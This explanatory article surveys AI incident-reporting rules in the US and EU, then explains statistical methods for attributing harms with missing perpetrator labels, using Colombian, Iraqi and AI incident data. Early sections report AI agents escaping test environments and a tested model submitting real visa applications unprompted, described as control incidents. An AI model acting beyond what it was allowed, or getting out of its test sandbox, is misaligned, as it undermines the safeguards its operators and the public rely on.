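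The United States has no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI system (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Other American laws require disclosure only in particular circumstances. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it decides that the incident matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data.

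### Testing the thresholds on the Hugging Face breach

Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. SB 53 covers the loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois have adopted essentially the same definition, so their laws would probably not have covered the breach either. Fischer and Presta write that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the states' standard by the end of November. The securities rule did not apply to OpenAI because it was not a public company.

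OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out, covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

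The breach arguably led to none of these. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

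The AI Office nevertheless sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered about their incidents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews' reporting. The Office has had enforcement powers since August. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) that OpenAI had filed no formal report in a separate case, the RubyGems incident.

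The Commission's template for reports on general-purpose models makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the law firm alliance act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may ease some of the fears McGregor describes, but it does not by itself stop a claimant from relying on the facts reported.

The federal arrangements in the United States began with a different incident. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website instead of filling in a practice form. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling AI companies that they must disclose and remedy security incidents. It called this a national security obligation but specified no means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration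 mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and put the defence official Emil Michael in charge of designing a reporting process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines the safeguards its operator relies on. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, and the guidance also provides for reports of near misses.

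The Hugging Face breach appears to fit this definition well, so a developer could now report a similar breach to the federal government under a definition written for such cases. However, the guidance containing it is voluntary. The task force's demand carries no stated penalty, although it sounds compulsory.

In November, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least 12 months to encourage reporting, as Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. A month earlier, they had warned companies of unspecified consequences if they failed to report. The new approach addresses only part of the problem McGregor describes, because victims can still sue a company even if agencies don't penalise it for what it reports.

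### How a reporting duty changes the data

The new duties fall mainly on developers, since Article 55 and the state laws apply to companies that build advanced models. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system reports to the authorities, while a deployer that sees a danger must notify the provider, according to the online guide Agent Liability EU. The provider may then report a harm caused mostly by how a customer used the system. Under data-breach laws, however, if an AI agent steals personal data from a hospital's computers, the hospital may have to report the breach, regardless of who built the agent.

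Requiring only one group to report harms can raise that group's share of the records even if no one's conduct changes. Suppose developers' mistakes cause 100 harms in a year, deployers' mistakes cause another 100, and 10% of each reach a database. Developers account for 10 of the 20 entries, or 50%. Then a new law requires only developers to report, and 60% of their harms reach the database. They now account for 60 of 70 entries, or 86%, although they still cause half of the harms.

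More generally, let *q* be the true share of harms that developers cause, and let *c*_dev and *c*_dep be the chances that the database records a harm caused by a developer and by a deployer. The developers' share of the entries is then:

*q* × *c*_dev / (*q* × *c*_dev + (1 − *q*) × *c*_dep)

If both kinds of harm have the same chance of being recorded, the chances cancel out and the share of entries equals the true share, *q*. A database that records 5% of each kind gives the right shares on average, while one that records 90% of one kind and 45% of the other does not. More reporting makes the shares more accurate only if it brings the ratio of the two chances closer to 1.

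The effect on public databases may take time to appear. The EU requires companies to report to authorities, not to the public, so an incident reaches the databases only if somebody also publishes it. The New York and Illinois laws may produce few reports at first, since no escape so far has clearly met their definition. The federal process that Michael is designing could have a larger effect if companies use it and officials publish the results. The task force has also discussed encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). These organisations may know much about the damage an attack did to them but very little about who built the attacker's tools.

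## Filling in an unknown responsible party

A record in a database may have a blank *responsibility label*, the field that names who did the harm. The simplest response is to leave such records out and calculate each party's share from the rest. This assumes that the unnamed culprits divide up in the same proportions as the named ones, so it is less cautious than it looks. Amado, Acero and colleagues (2022) call this kind of assumption very strong in *Informe metodológico del proyecto conjunto JEP-CEV-HRDAG de integración de datos*, the methods report of a project for Colombia's truth commission. They argue that every statistic depends on a model, even when the analyst doesn't say what the model assumes.

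### Limits that need no assumption

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 records of killings, each committed by either A or B. A is named in 600 records, B in 250 and nobody in 150. A's share is 60% if B committed all 150 unlabelled killings, and 75% if A did. As long as the labels are right, A's share must lie between those two figures. The gap between them always equals the proportion of unlabelled records, here 15 percentage points, so adding more records does not narrow it if the same proportion are unlabelled.

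Any single figure for A's share of the killings depends on an assumption about the unlabelled records. If analysts drop those records, A committed 600 of 850 killings, or 70.6%. They get the same answer if they assume that the records contain no other useful information and that labels are *missing at random*, meaning that, given the recorded fields, whether a label is missing does not depend on who the culprit was. But witnesses may have been more afraid of B, and B may have committed four-fifths of the unlabelled killings. A would then have committed 630 of the 1,000, or 63%. Analysts cannot tell from the records which figure is right, because the two calculations differ only in what they assume about the missing labels.

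In Iraq the limits were too wide to be of much use. Iraq Body Count, a nongovernmental organisation, has collected reports of civilian deaths since the American-led invasion of March 2003. *Violent Deaths of Iraqi Civilians, 2003–2008* (Hicks, Dardagan and colleagues, 2011) analysed its records for the first five years and found 92,614 deaths. It attributed 12% of them to Coalition forces, 11% to anti-Coalition forces and 74% to unknown perpetrators. The Coalition's true share could therefore be anything from 12% to 86%, and the anti-Coalition forces' from 11% to 85%.

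Leaving out the unknowns would have been worse. The Coalition caused 54% of the deaths labelled with one of the two sides, but that figure mostly reflects how Iraq Body Count assigned labels. Coalition forces were identifiable by their uniforms and aircraft. Insurgents dressed as civilians, so the organisation labelled them "anti-Coalition" only if they attacked a Coalition target or an associated one, such as an Iraqi police checkpoint. If the same group bombed a market, Iraq Body Count labelled the deaths "unknown", generally even where the circumstances might have allowed an inference about the culprit. The chance of a missing label depended heavily on who the killer was, so the labels were not missing at random.

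Knowing how deaths came to be labelled unknown can narrow the limits without a statistical model. About 44,750 of the unknown deaths occurred in events lasting two days or less, in which attackers who looked like civilians struck a civilian target. Uniformed Coalition troops probably committed few of those killings. The other 23,646 came from longer battles or totals issued by hospitals and morgues, where the evidence linking deaths to a perpetrator is weaker. If the Coalition committed none of the first group and could have committed all of the second, its highest possible share falls from 86% to 38%.

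Limits can also show who caused most of the recorded deaths in a shorter period. In the first year of the war, Hicks and colleagues attributed 52% of the recorded deaths to the Coalition. If those labels are right, the Coalition caused most of that year's recorded deaths, whoever caused the rest.

### How multiple imputation works

Analysts who want a narrower answer have to use the other fields in the records. An unlabelled killing may have a date, a place, a weapon and a description of the victim, and labelled killings with similar details offer a clue to who did it. *Multiple imputation*, which the statistician Donald Rubin proposed in the 1970s, uses such clues to fill in each missing field many times at random, so that the uncertainty carries into the result. It has five steps:

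1. Analysts fit a model to the labelled records. The model might show that, in one district in one year, A committed most of the killings with a particular weapon.
2. For each unlabelled record, the model gives a probability for each possible culprit, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. Software then draws a label at random with those chances. Always choosing A would give A too many killings and hide the doubt.
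3. The software fills in every blank in this way to produce one completed file, then starts again and produces another. It also varies the model slightly from file to file, since the model itself is uncertain.
4. Analysts calculate the share they want from each completed file.
5. They combine the results using Rubin's rules.

Let *m* be the number of completed files, *Q*ⱼ the estimate from file *j*, and *U*ⱼ the variance that this estimate would have if every label in the file were real. The combined estimate *Q̄* is the average of the *Q*ⱼ. Its variance, *T*, has two parts:

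*B* = Σ(*Q*ⱼ − *Q̄*)² / (*m* − 1)

*T* = *Ū* + (1 + 1/*m*) × *B*

*Ū* is the average of the *U*ⱼ and measures ordinary sampling error. *B* measures how much the estimates vary across the completed files, which is the uncertainty due to the blanks. The factor 1 + 1/*m* corrects for the small number of files.

Suppose five completed versions of the 1,000 records put A's share at 68%, 70%, 69%, 72% and 71%. The average is 70%. If the analysts are describing only these 1,000 killings, there is no sampling error, so *Ū* is zero. The squared differences from the average add up to 10, so *B* is 2.5 and *T* is 1.2 × 2.5 = 3. The standard error is the square root of 3, or about 1.7 percentage points. With so few versions, the 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either way, from 65% to 75%. An analyst who used only the second version would have reported 70% with no uncertainty.

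In the interview *In Colombia*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Valentina Rozo Ángel, an analyst who worked on the Colombian data, is asked whether statistics can eliminate uncertainty. She answers "quite the opposite" and says they allow researchers to include it in their findings.

However, the interval does not account for doubt about whether labels are missing at random, which the usual version of the method assumes. If witnesses kept quiet about B for reasons not recorded in any field, all five files would overstate A's share, and their close agreement would make the error harder to notice.

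### Who killed whom in Colombia

The Colombian project is the largest application of these methods to human rights records. In 2016 the government signed a peace agreement with the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla force, and set up a truth commission. The commission worked with a special court and HRDAG to produce statistics on the conflict. Gargiulo's *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets* reports that the team processed over 12.5 million records from 112 databases supplied by 44 organisations.

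After removing duplicates, Amado and colleagues had records of 374,567 killings between 1985 and 2018 that clearly belonged to the conflict. For 195,897 of them (52%), nobody had recorded which group was responsible. The perpetrator was also missing from 67% of records of forced displacement, 54% of enforced disappearance, 29% of kidnapping and 19% of child recruitment.

The team also had to fill in whether another 104,050 killings were part of the conflict. The records did not show this, because police and forensic databases cover ordinary crime too. Experts on the conflict wrote rules for some of these cases, and a few of the rules used probabilities. For example, a charge of "acts of barbarity" gave a killing a 75% chance of counting as part of the conflict. The model filled in the rest. This raised the number of recorded conflict killings to an estimated 450,666, with an interval of 436,747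 to 464,585.

Age, sex, ethnicity, place and year are weak predictors of who was responsible, so the team also used the free text in the original records, such as accounts of the event or the victim's occupation. They trained a neural network on labelled records to recognise wording associated with each armed group. The network then scored every record for each group, and the team added these scores to the imputation model as extra fields. To fill in a missing label, the software found labelled records for which the imputation model made similar predictions, chose one at random and copied its label.

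The network distinguished labelled killings by paramilitaries or the FARC from other labelled killings almost perfectly, but it may be less accurate on unlabelled ones. Labelled records often have a fuller account, which may describe the group responsible. Unlabelled records may lack those details, and the team could not check the network's accuracy on them.

The table shows the 2 August 2022 edition's results for killings. The limits in the third column follow from the team's counts of the 374,567 killings that clearly belonged to the conflict. The last two columns also include the killings that the model assigned to the conflict.

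| Group | Share of labelled killings | Limits with no assumption | Share after imputation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paramilitaries | 56% | 27–79% | 45% | 39–52% |
| FARC | 23% | 11–63% | 21% | 16–27% |
| State agents | 7% | 3–56% | 12% | 7–18% |
| Other groups | 5% | 2–54% | 9% | 5–12% |
| Multiple | 6% | 3–55% | 6% | 4–8% |
| ELN (a smaller guerrilla force) | 3% | 2–54% | 4% | 2–6% |
| Other guerrillas | 1% | 0–53% | 2% | 1–3% |

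Without an assumption about who committed the unlabelled killings, an analyst cannot tell from the records which group killed the most people. With imputation, the intervals for the paramilitaries and the FARC are far apart. Subtracting the labelled killings from the completed totals implies that state agents committed about 16% of the killings whose perpetrator the model filled in, compared with 7% of the labelled killings. Dropping the unlabelled records would therefore have understated the state's share considerably.

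These results come from ten completed files. Colombia's statistics office has since published 100 files each for killings, disappearances, kidnappings and child recruitment. Gargiulo, Durán and colleagues (2024) describe software for combining them in *verdata*. They wrote it partly because researchers might otherwise treat a single file as the data. The perpetrator listed for a killing can change from one file to the next, so no one file can show who committed it. Amado and colleagues also warn that their "imputación estadística" is unrelated to the Spanish legal term *imputación*, which means attributing a crime to someone.

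### How firm the Colombian shares are

Four days after the commission presented its report, 52 associations of reserve soldiers and police circulated a document criticising its findings and recommendations in general, according to Sur's *El paramilitarismo el actor armado más violento del conflicto*. A sceptic could reasonably question two of the statisticians' decisions that directly affect how blame is divided between the guerrillas and the state.

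Amado and colleagues treated records that listed the perpetrator only as "guerrillas" as if the perpetrator were unknown, because they considered these records unreliable. Many victims appeared in several databases, so the team could compare the entries. Among victims with at least one "unspecified guerrilla" record, 44% also had a record that listed the paramilitaries, the state, another non-guerrilla group or several groups. Among victims with a record that listed the FARC, the figure was 15%. The team still used the word "guerrilla" as an input to the neural network.

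They also tested the alternative of dividing these killings among the guerrilla groups in the proportions found in the records that named one. The paramilitaries' share fell from 45% to 40% and the FARC's rose from 21% to 27%, which still left the paramilitaries well ahead. This test answers the objection well, but it covers only one decision and still relies on the assumption that the other labels are missing at random.

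An error in that assumption would change the order only if about 54,000 of the killings that the model assigned to the paramilitaries belonged to the FARC instead. On average, the completed files attribute 205,028 killings to the paramilitaries and 96,592 to the FARC. The model assigned about 105,000 of the paramilitaries' total, and the rest were already labelled. Just over half of the model's assignments to the paramilitaries would therefore have to be wrong, which is possible but unlikely, because they had more than twice as many labelled killings as the FARC. This makes the ranking much more certain than the figure of 45%.

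The other questionable decision was to count combatants who died in combat along with civilians, which the team did because it could not yet separate them. The state's 12% therefore includes some deaths of armed opponents. It estimates how often state agents killed, lawfully or not.

Much of this detail did not reach the public. ABColombia's (2022) summary gave the shares as 45% for paramilitaries, 27% for guerrillas and 12% for state agents, without intervals, so readers could not tell that the state's share might be as low as 7% or as high as 18%. In Peru, where another truth commission had to deal with deaths with no recorded perpetrator, the treatment of those records became part of a long dispute.

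Filling in missing fields also doesn't account for victims who appear in no database. Gargiulo (2025), in *From disparate lists to population estimates*, treats missing fields and missing victims as separate problems within one procedure, and uses the completed records to estimate how many deaths went unrecorded.

### Disputed and joint attributions

A label for the responsible party can be doubtful even when it isn't blank, because two sources may blame different groups or two groups may have acted together. Hicks and colleagues could not reliably attribute 2,227 crossfire deaths in Iraq Body Count's records to a single perpetrator. They reported these deaths separately rather than dividing them between the two sides.

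The Colombian team likewise kept "multiple" as a separate category. If the paramilitaries took part in every killing in that category, they were involved in about 51% of the killings, compared with the 45% attributed to them alone. But the category seems to mix joint killings with disputed ones. When the team took the unreliable guerrilla records at face value, "multiple" doubled from 6% to 12% because more victims had entries that contradicted each other. Such contradictions are poor evidence that two groups acted together.

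Airwars, a British organisation that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, deals with doubt by grading each reported event. An event is "confirmed" if a military force has accepted responsibility, and "fair" if at least two credible sources reported it and the force was probably active nearby. It is "weak" if the claim has only one source, and "contested" if sources blame different forces. Airwars marks an event "discounted" if the dead were probably combatants or another party was probably responsible. In Syria and Iraq, where American, Russian, Syrian and Iraqi aircraft bombed some of the same areas, the "contested" grade showed where sources disagreed about who was responsible.

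Researchers can use the grades to calculate a force's share from "confirmed" events alone, then add the "fair" ones to see how much the result depends on the standard of evidence. However, counting only confirmed events favours forces that deny responsibility. The American-led coalition against Islamic State admitted killing more than 1,000 civilians, while Russia acknowledged almost none of the deaths attributed to its campaign in Syria. A count of confirmed events alone would therefore make the coalition look far more dangerous than Russia.

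The label "coalition" can also be correct but too broad. In June 2015 an air strike on a bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija killed about 70 civilians. The coalition accepted that one of its members had carried out the strike, but the Dutch government did not publicly admit until 2019 that the aircraft were Dutch. Until then, survivors could not tell from the entry "coalition" which government to ask for compensation.

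AI incident records could use similar grades. The AI Incident Database describes every developer and deployer as "alleged", so its role fields don't distinguish a company that has admitted supplying a system from one that denies it. Grading each role separately would help most with upstream suppliers. For example, a record might list a chatbot's deployer as confirmed and the maker of its language model as contested.

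### Blank labels in AI incident records

The AI Incident Database has proportionally fewer blanks than the Colombian files. The developer, the deployer or both were unknown in 28.5% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied. If large technology companies had an unrecorded role in all of those, their share would rise from 35% to 63.5%. This upper limit assumes that the completed fields name everyone involved, which is doubtful because they may omit component suppliers.

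The range of possible shares is wider for deliberate misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues' merged list names neither party for 45% of the malicious incidents, so a company's highest possible share of those incidents is at least 45 percentage points above its recorded share.

Multiple imputation could narrow the range only if the labelled incidents resembled the unlabelled ones, and they mostly don't. The incidents with neither party known mostly involved deepfakes. Many were scams, including one in which fraudsters posing as the actor Brad Pitt took $850,000 from a French woman. The labelled incidents include 41 Tesla crashes, in which the car itself identified the manufacturer. A model trained on such cases would be much better at predicting the responsible party when it is a company that operates openly than when it is an anonymous fraudster.

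Using only the labelled deepfakes would help, but not enough, because investigators are more likely to identify a pupil who shares fake nude images with classmates than a criminal gang in another country. Richards and colleagues point out that social media companies make this harder by letting people post deepfakes under pseudonyms without declaring where the material came from. Whether a name is missing therefore depends partly on who the person is and how hard they tried to hide, and few of the recorded fields cover either.

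Another limitation of the Colombian software is that it copies labels from existing records, so it can only choose a culprit that already appears in them. That was acceptable in Colombia, where seven categories covered every group, but it would matter more for AI because new tools appear constantly. A maker of voice-cloning software who appears in no record could never receive a share of responsibility. Filling in a type of developer, such as "company offering a paid online service" or "publisher of a model that anyone can download", would be more realistic. This could help a regulator learn where voice fraud comes from, but it would not give a victim anyone to sue.

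Several existing fields could help with that narrower task. The date rules out tools that did not yet exist. The description and attached news articles may mention the kind of recording, the platform where it appeared and the price of the tool. A language model could read these texts much as the Colombian network read witness accounts. The type of victim also helps, since the tools used to harass schoolgirls differ from those used to imitate a company's finance director. Databases could also record details that investigators sometimes find, such as a watermark or hidden data in the file.

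Editors would first have to say what each blank means. It may mean that the party is unknown, that nobody checked the field, or that the role did not exist. When a private person makes a deepfake to harass someone, for example, there is no deployer under the EU's definition, so software that filled in the blank would add a false entry. The entries for different roles also have to be consistent with each other. A Colombian record needed one perpetrator, but an AI record may need a developer, a deployer and an upstream supplier. Filling in each field separately could pair a company with a model it has never used.

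### A test for AI records

Suppose a database holds 1,000 frauds committed with cloned voices. Investigators have traced the tool in 200 of them, of which 150 used a paid online service and 50 used a model that the fraudster had downloaded. The tool used in the other 800 is unknown. Without any assumption about those cases, online services could account for anywhere from 15% to 95% of the frauds. If we assume that labels are missing at random, the estimate is 75%.

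The untraced frauds probably include a larger proportion of downloaded models than the traced ones, so the 75% may be too high for them. An online service keeps account and payment records that the police can ask for, while a downloaded model can run on the fraudster's own computer without creating such records. Analysts can't measure this difference from the records they have, but they can test how different assumptions about it change the result. Among the traced frauds, the odds of an online service are 150 to 50, or 3 to 1. The table shows the effect of assuming lower odds among the untraced ones.

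| Odds of an online service among untraced frauds | Online services' share of untraced frauds | Online services' share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 (same as among traced frauds) | 75% | 75% |
| 1 to 1 (one-third as high) | 50% | 55% |
| 3 to 10 (one-tenth as high) | 23% | 33% |

The middle row is quite plausible. It would be correct if investigators had traced 27% of the frauds that used an online service and 11% of those that used a downloaded model. Online services would no longer account for most of the frauds if the odds among untraced cases were about a quarter of those among traced ones. Reporting this threshold would let readers judge whether traceability could differ that much. In a full analysis, the software would apply each set of odds while filling in the missing values, so every row would also have its own interval.

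Researchers could get better evidence from cases whose culprit was recorded as unknown. They could choose 50 of the 800 untraced frauds at random and pay investigators to pursue them much harder than the police had. They could also find old entries whose culprit was later identified in a prosecution, then check whether a model using only the original entry would have predicted that culprit. Prosecuted cases are an uneven sample because they over-represent culprits who can be caught. The random sample would be more informative, although some of the 50 cases would probably remain unsolved.

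## Estimating the harms that no list recorded

Multiple imputation cannot account for harms that were never entered in a database, and one party may have caused most of them. *Multiple systems estimation* uses the overlaps among several incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them. Biologists call the technique capture-recapture and use it to count animals.

### Two lists and their overlap

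A biologist nets 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 50 fish, and ten of them are marked. Since a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish, which puts the total at about 500.

The same reasoning works for lists of harms. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of cases on two lists, *m* the number on both, and *N* the unknown total. If the first list covers the same proportion of the second list's cases as it does of all cases, then:

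*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, and therefore *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Manrique-Vallier and colleagues call this the Petersen estimator. It needs four assumptions:

1. The population is closed, meaning that both lists draw on the same fixed set of cases. Two lists that cover different years would hardly overlap, and the formula would give an absurdly high total.
2. The matching is correct. If analysts fail to notice that two records describe the same case, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. False matches have the opposite effect.
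3. The lists are independent, so being on one does not change a case's chance of being on the other.
4. Every case has the same *capture probability*, its chance of appearing on a given list. The two lists may differ in how much they cover.

The last two assumptions rarely hold for human rights records. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues learned from victims' communities and local activists that interviewers' chances of hearing about a killing depend mainly on whether survivors trust them and whether they can reach the place. Communities also tend to know adults better than children, so they report a larger share of adult deaths than of child deaths.

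In Guatemala, a Catholic project and a coalition of mostly left-wing organisations both collected testimony. Witnesses who trusted one were less likely to talk to the other. This negative *list dependence* makes the overlap between the lists smaller than expected by chance, so the two-list formula overestimates the total. Positive dependence, as when two projects interview the same families, leads to an underestimate.

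### Two actors on the same two lists

Suppose two organisations have each compiled a list of harms, and every record correctly names the responsible party, either Actor A or Actor B.

| | Actor A | Actor B | Both actors pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on the first list | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| Cases on the second list | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Cases on both lists | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Cases on at least one list | 336 | 76 | 412 |
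| Estimated total | 600 | 400 | 824 |

Actor A has 336 of the 412 recorded cases, or 82%. But 64 of A's 160 cases on the second list are also on the first, which suggests that the first list covers 40% of A's cases. Only 4 of B's 40 cases on the second list are also on the first, which suggests that it covers 10% of B's. After correcting for this difference in coverage, A has an estimated 600 of 1,000 cases, or 60%. A's share falls because the two lists together contain more than half of A's estimated cases but less than a fifth of B's.

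Pooling the two actors' cases before applying the formula gives an estimate of 824 instead of 1,000. The lists are independent only within each actor's cases. A case on the first list is probably one of A's, and A's cases are also more likely to be on the second list. This makes the pooled overlap larger than it would be if every case had the same chance of being recorded. Statisticians deal with this by dividing the cases into *strata*, subgroups whose members have similar capture probabilities, and making a separate estimate for each. Strata are commonly defined by place, period and perpetrator. When the perpetrator is missing from many records, analysts have to fill it in first, and any error puts cases in the wrong stratum.

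Stratifying does not help if the lists share sources. Suppose that B really caused 400 harms, but both organisations heard about many of them from the same charity. Each list still has 40 of B's cases, and 20 of those are now on both. The estimate for B falls from 400 to 40 × 40 / 20 = 80. A's estimated share becomes 600 of 680, or 88%. Its share of the recorded cases is 85% and its true share is 60%, so the correction has made the error worse.

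Small overlaps make the estimates unreliable even when every assumption holds. One more match would cut B's original estimate from 400 to 320, and one fewer would raise it to 533. A common correction for small samples, due to Chapman, is (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1. It gives 596 cases for A and 335 for B, with a 95% interval for B of about 100 to 570. If A stays at 596, its share falls from 86% to 51% as B rises across that interval.

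### Three or more lists

A third list lets analysts detect some kinds of dependence. Each case then has one of eight patterns of presence and absence across the lists. The number of cases on the first and second lists but not the third is *n*₁₁₀, the number on the third alone is *n*₀₀₁, and so on. Analysts can observe all eight counts except *n*₀₀₀, the number of cases on no list.

In 1972 the statistician Stephen Fienberg proposed using log-linear models for this problem. Such a model expresses the logarithm of the expected number in each cell as a sum of terms: a constant, one term for each list, and one for each pair of lists that seem to depend on each other. If the first and second lists are dependent, for example, the model is:

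log *m*ᵢⱼₖ = *u* + *u*₁₍ᵢ₎ + *u*₂₍ⱼ₎ + *u*₃₍ₖ₎ + *u*₁₂₍ᵢⱼ₎

Here *i*, *j* and *k* are 1 if a case is on the corresponding list and 0 if it is not. The last term allows the first two lists to overlap more or less than chance would predict. A model can include such a term for every pair, but it must leave out a term for all three lists together, because there would then be more unknowns than counts. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the first two lists are associated to the same degree among cases on the third list as among cases missing from it:

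(*n*₁₁₁ × *n*₀₀₁) / (*n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁) = (*n*₁₁₀ × *n*₀₀₀) / (*n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀)

Rearranging this gives the missing number:

*n*₀₀₀ = (*n*₁₁₁ × *n*₀₀₁ × *n*₁₀₀ × *n*₀₁₀) / (*n*₁₀₁ × *n*₀₁₁ × *n*₁₁₀)

This can correct the estimate for Actor B. Suppose court files provide a third list of 40 of B's cases, and the courts have no connection with the charity. Of the 40, two are on both of the other lists, two are on the first but not the second, two are on the second but not the first, and 34 are new. Of the cases not in the court files, 18 are on both of the first two lists, 18 are on the first alone and 18 are on the second alone. The three lists hold 94 cases, and the formula gives *n*₀₀₀ = (2 × 34 × 18 × 18) / (2 × 2 × 18) = 306. This brings the total to 400, which is correct.

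However, the result depends heavily on a few cases. The estimate would have been 580 if the court files had included one more of the cases on both other lists, and 239 if they had included one fewer. An analyst who knew that the courts worked separately could instead merge the first two lists into one list of 60 and use the two-list formula. The merged list shares six cases with the court files, so the estimate is again 60 × 40 / 6 = 400, but the same changes would move it only to 351 or 468. Knowing how people compiled the lists can therefore be more useful than a flexible model.

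With more lists, analysts have many possible models to choose from. For Bosnia, analysts at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had twelve sources. They made two-list estimates for pairs of sources, decided which results looked plausible, and assumed that pairs giving much higher or lower results were dependent. They could explain some of the dependence, because two projects were both based in Sarajevo and covered deaths there better than elsewhere. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues consider the procedure hard to justify formally. Its weakness is that the final estimate depends partly on what the analysts consider plausible.

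Latent-class models approach the problem differently. They assume that cases belong to hidden groups, and that the lists are independent within each group. Let π_k be the proportion of cases in group *k*, and *p*_jk the chance that list *j* records a case in that group. The chance that a case is on no list is then:

*P*₀ = Σ_k π_k × (1 − *p*_1k) × (1 − *p*_2k) × …

If the lists hold *n* different cases, the estimated total is *n* / (1 − *P*₀). In the pooled example, 60% of cases belong to A, and the two lists miss 60% and 73% of them. The other 40% belong to B, and each list misses 90% of them. The probability that both lists miss a case, *P*₀, is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.733 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.588, and the estimated total is 412 / 0.412 = 1,000. A model that could separate the two groups without data on who caused each harm would correct the pooled estimate of 824. Two lists are too few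 for that, because they provide only three counts.

A Bayesian version that Manrique-Vallier proposed in 2016 lets the data influence how many groups the model uses. It starts with a wide range of possible groupings and gives more weight to those that fit the observed patterns. It produces a range of possible totals with a probability for each. Analysts have used it to estimate how many people disappeared in the last three days of Sri Lanka's civil war and how many leaders of Colombian social movements were killed in 2016 and 2017. The model also allows victims in different groups to be more likely to appear on different lists. This was important in Peru, where nongovernmental organisations recorded victims of the armed forces more readily than those of the Shining Path guerrillas.

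### The number the data cannot check

Analysts can check a model only against the cases that appear on at least one list. When B's two lists shared a source, 20 cases were on both, 20 only on the first and 20 only on the second. A model with independent lists fits those counts perfectly and gives a total of 80. A model with strong positive dependence fits them equally well and gives 400, so analysts cannot use the 60 records to choose between the two models.

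Adding lists changes the form of this problem but does not remove it. With three lists, analysts can estimate the dependence between each pair, but they have to assume that there is no three-way dependence. Latent-class models require the assumption that the patterns among recorded cases also hold for unrecorded ones. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues say that analysts cannot use the data to learn or test how the number of cases missing from every list relates to the other counts. A group may also be so hard to observe that it hardly appears on any list, which leaves little evidence for any model to estimate its size. One proposal is to estimate only the number of cases whose chance of being recorded exceeds a chosen minimum.

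Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents' actions, where the true number was known. The method's 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs analysed; another 23 planned runs were excluded. In a separate simulation in which losses depended on the kind of action, only 18.7% of the intervals contained the true count, and the output gave no warning of this.

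Analysts can show how the result changes as they relax the assumption. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) does this for models with many lists. It sets a limit on the dependence that the usual model leaves out and calculates a range of totals instead of one figure. Analysts can work the two-list version by hand. The dependence is measured by θ, which is 1 when the lists are independent, above 1 when the dependence is positive and below 1 when it is negative. The number of unrecorded cases is θ times the ordinary formula's estimate, which was 264 for A and 324 for B in the first example.

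| Assumed dependence | A's total | B's total | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 for both | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| θ = 2 for both | 864 | 724 | 54% |
| θ = ½ for both | 468 | 238 | 66% |
| θ = ½ for A, 2 for B | 468 | 724 | 39% |

If the dependence is equally strong for both actors, the errors partly cancel, and A remains ahead until θ reaches about 4.3. But if appearing on one list makes A's cases less likely to appear on another and B's cases more likely to, the order can reverse under much weaker dependence. A critic who wants to overturn a ranking therefore has to explain why the dependence would differ between the two parties. In a conflict, this is often easy, because witnesses' willingness to talk to a particular organisation may depend on who killed their relatives.

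### Unstable models and missing overlaps

Critics can also object that reasonable models disagree. Farcomeni (2026), in *Smoothed population size estimation of human rights violations in Colombia 1985–2018*, raises this problem for the Colombian project's data. The project's final set of 34 lists allows about 17 billion patterns, nearly all of them empty. Farcomeni says that with so many lists, even log-linear models limited to pairs of lists become unstable. Latent-class estimates can be extreme and may change substantially when an analyst removes a single list.

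Farcomeni's alternative builds on a method named after the statistician Anne Chao, which uses only the number of cases on exactly one list (*f*₁) and on exactly two (*f*₂). If *n* is the number of recorded cases, the basic formula is:

*N* = *n* + *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

If many cases appear on only one list and few appear on two, this suggests that a large number appear on none. In the file that Farcomeni analysed, 441,869 killings were on at least one list, including 185,140 on exactly one and 92,071 on exactly two. The basic formula therefore adds about 186,000 unrecorded killings, for a total of about 628,000. Farcomeni's fuller model, which also accounts for the victims' characteristics and shares information between neighbouring regions and years, gives a total of more than 640,000.

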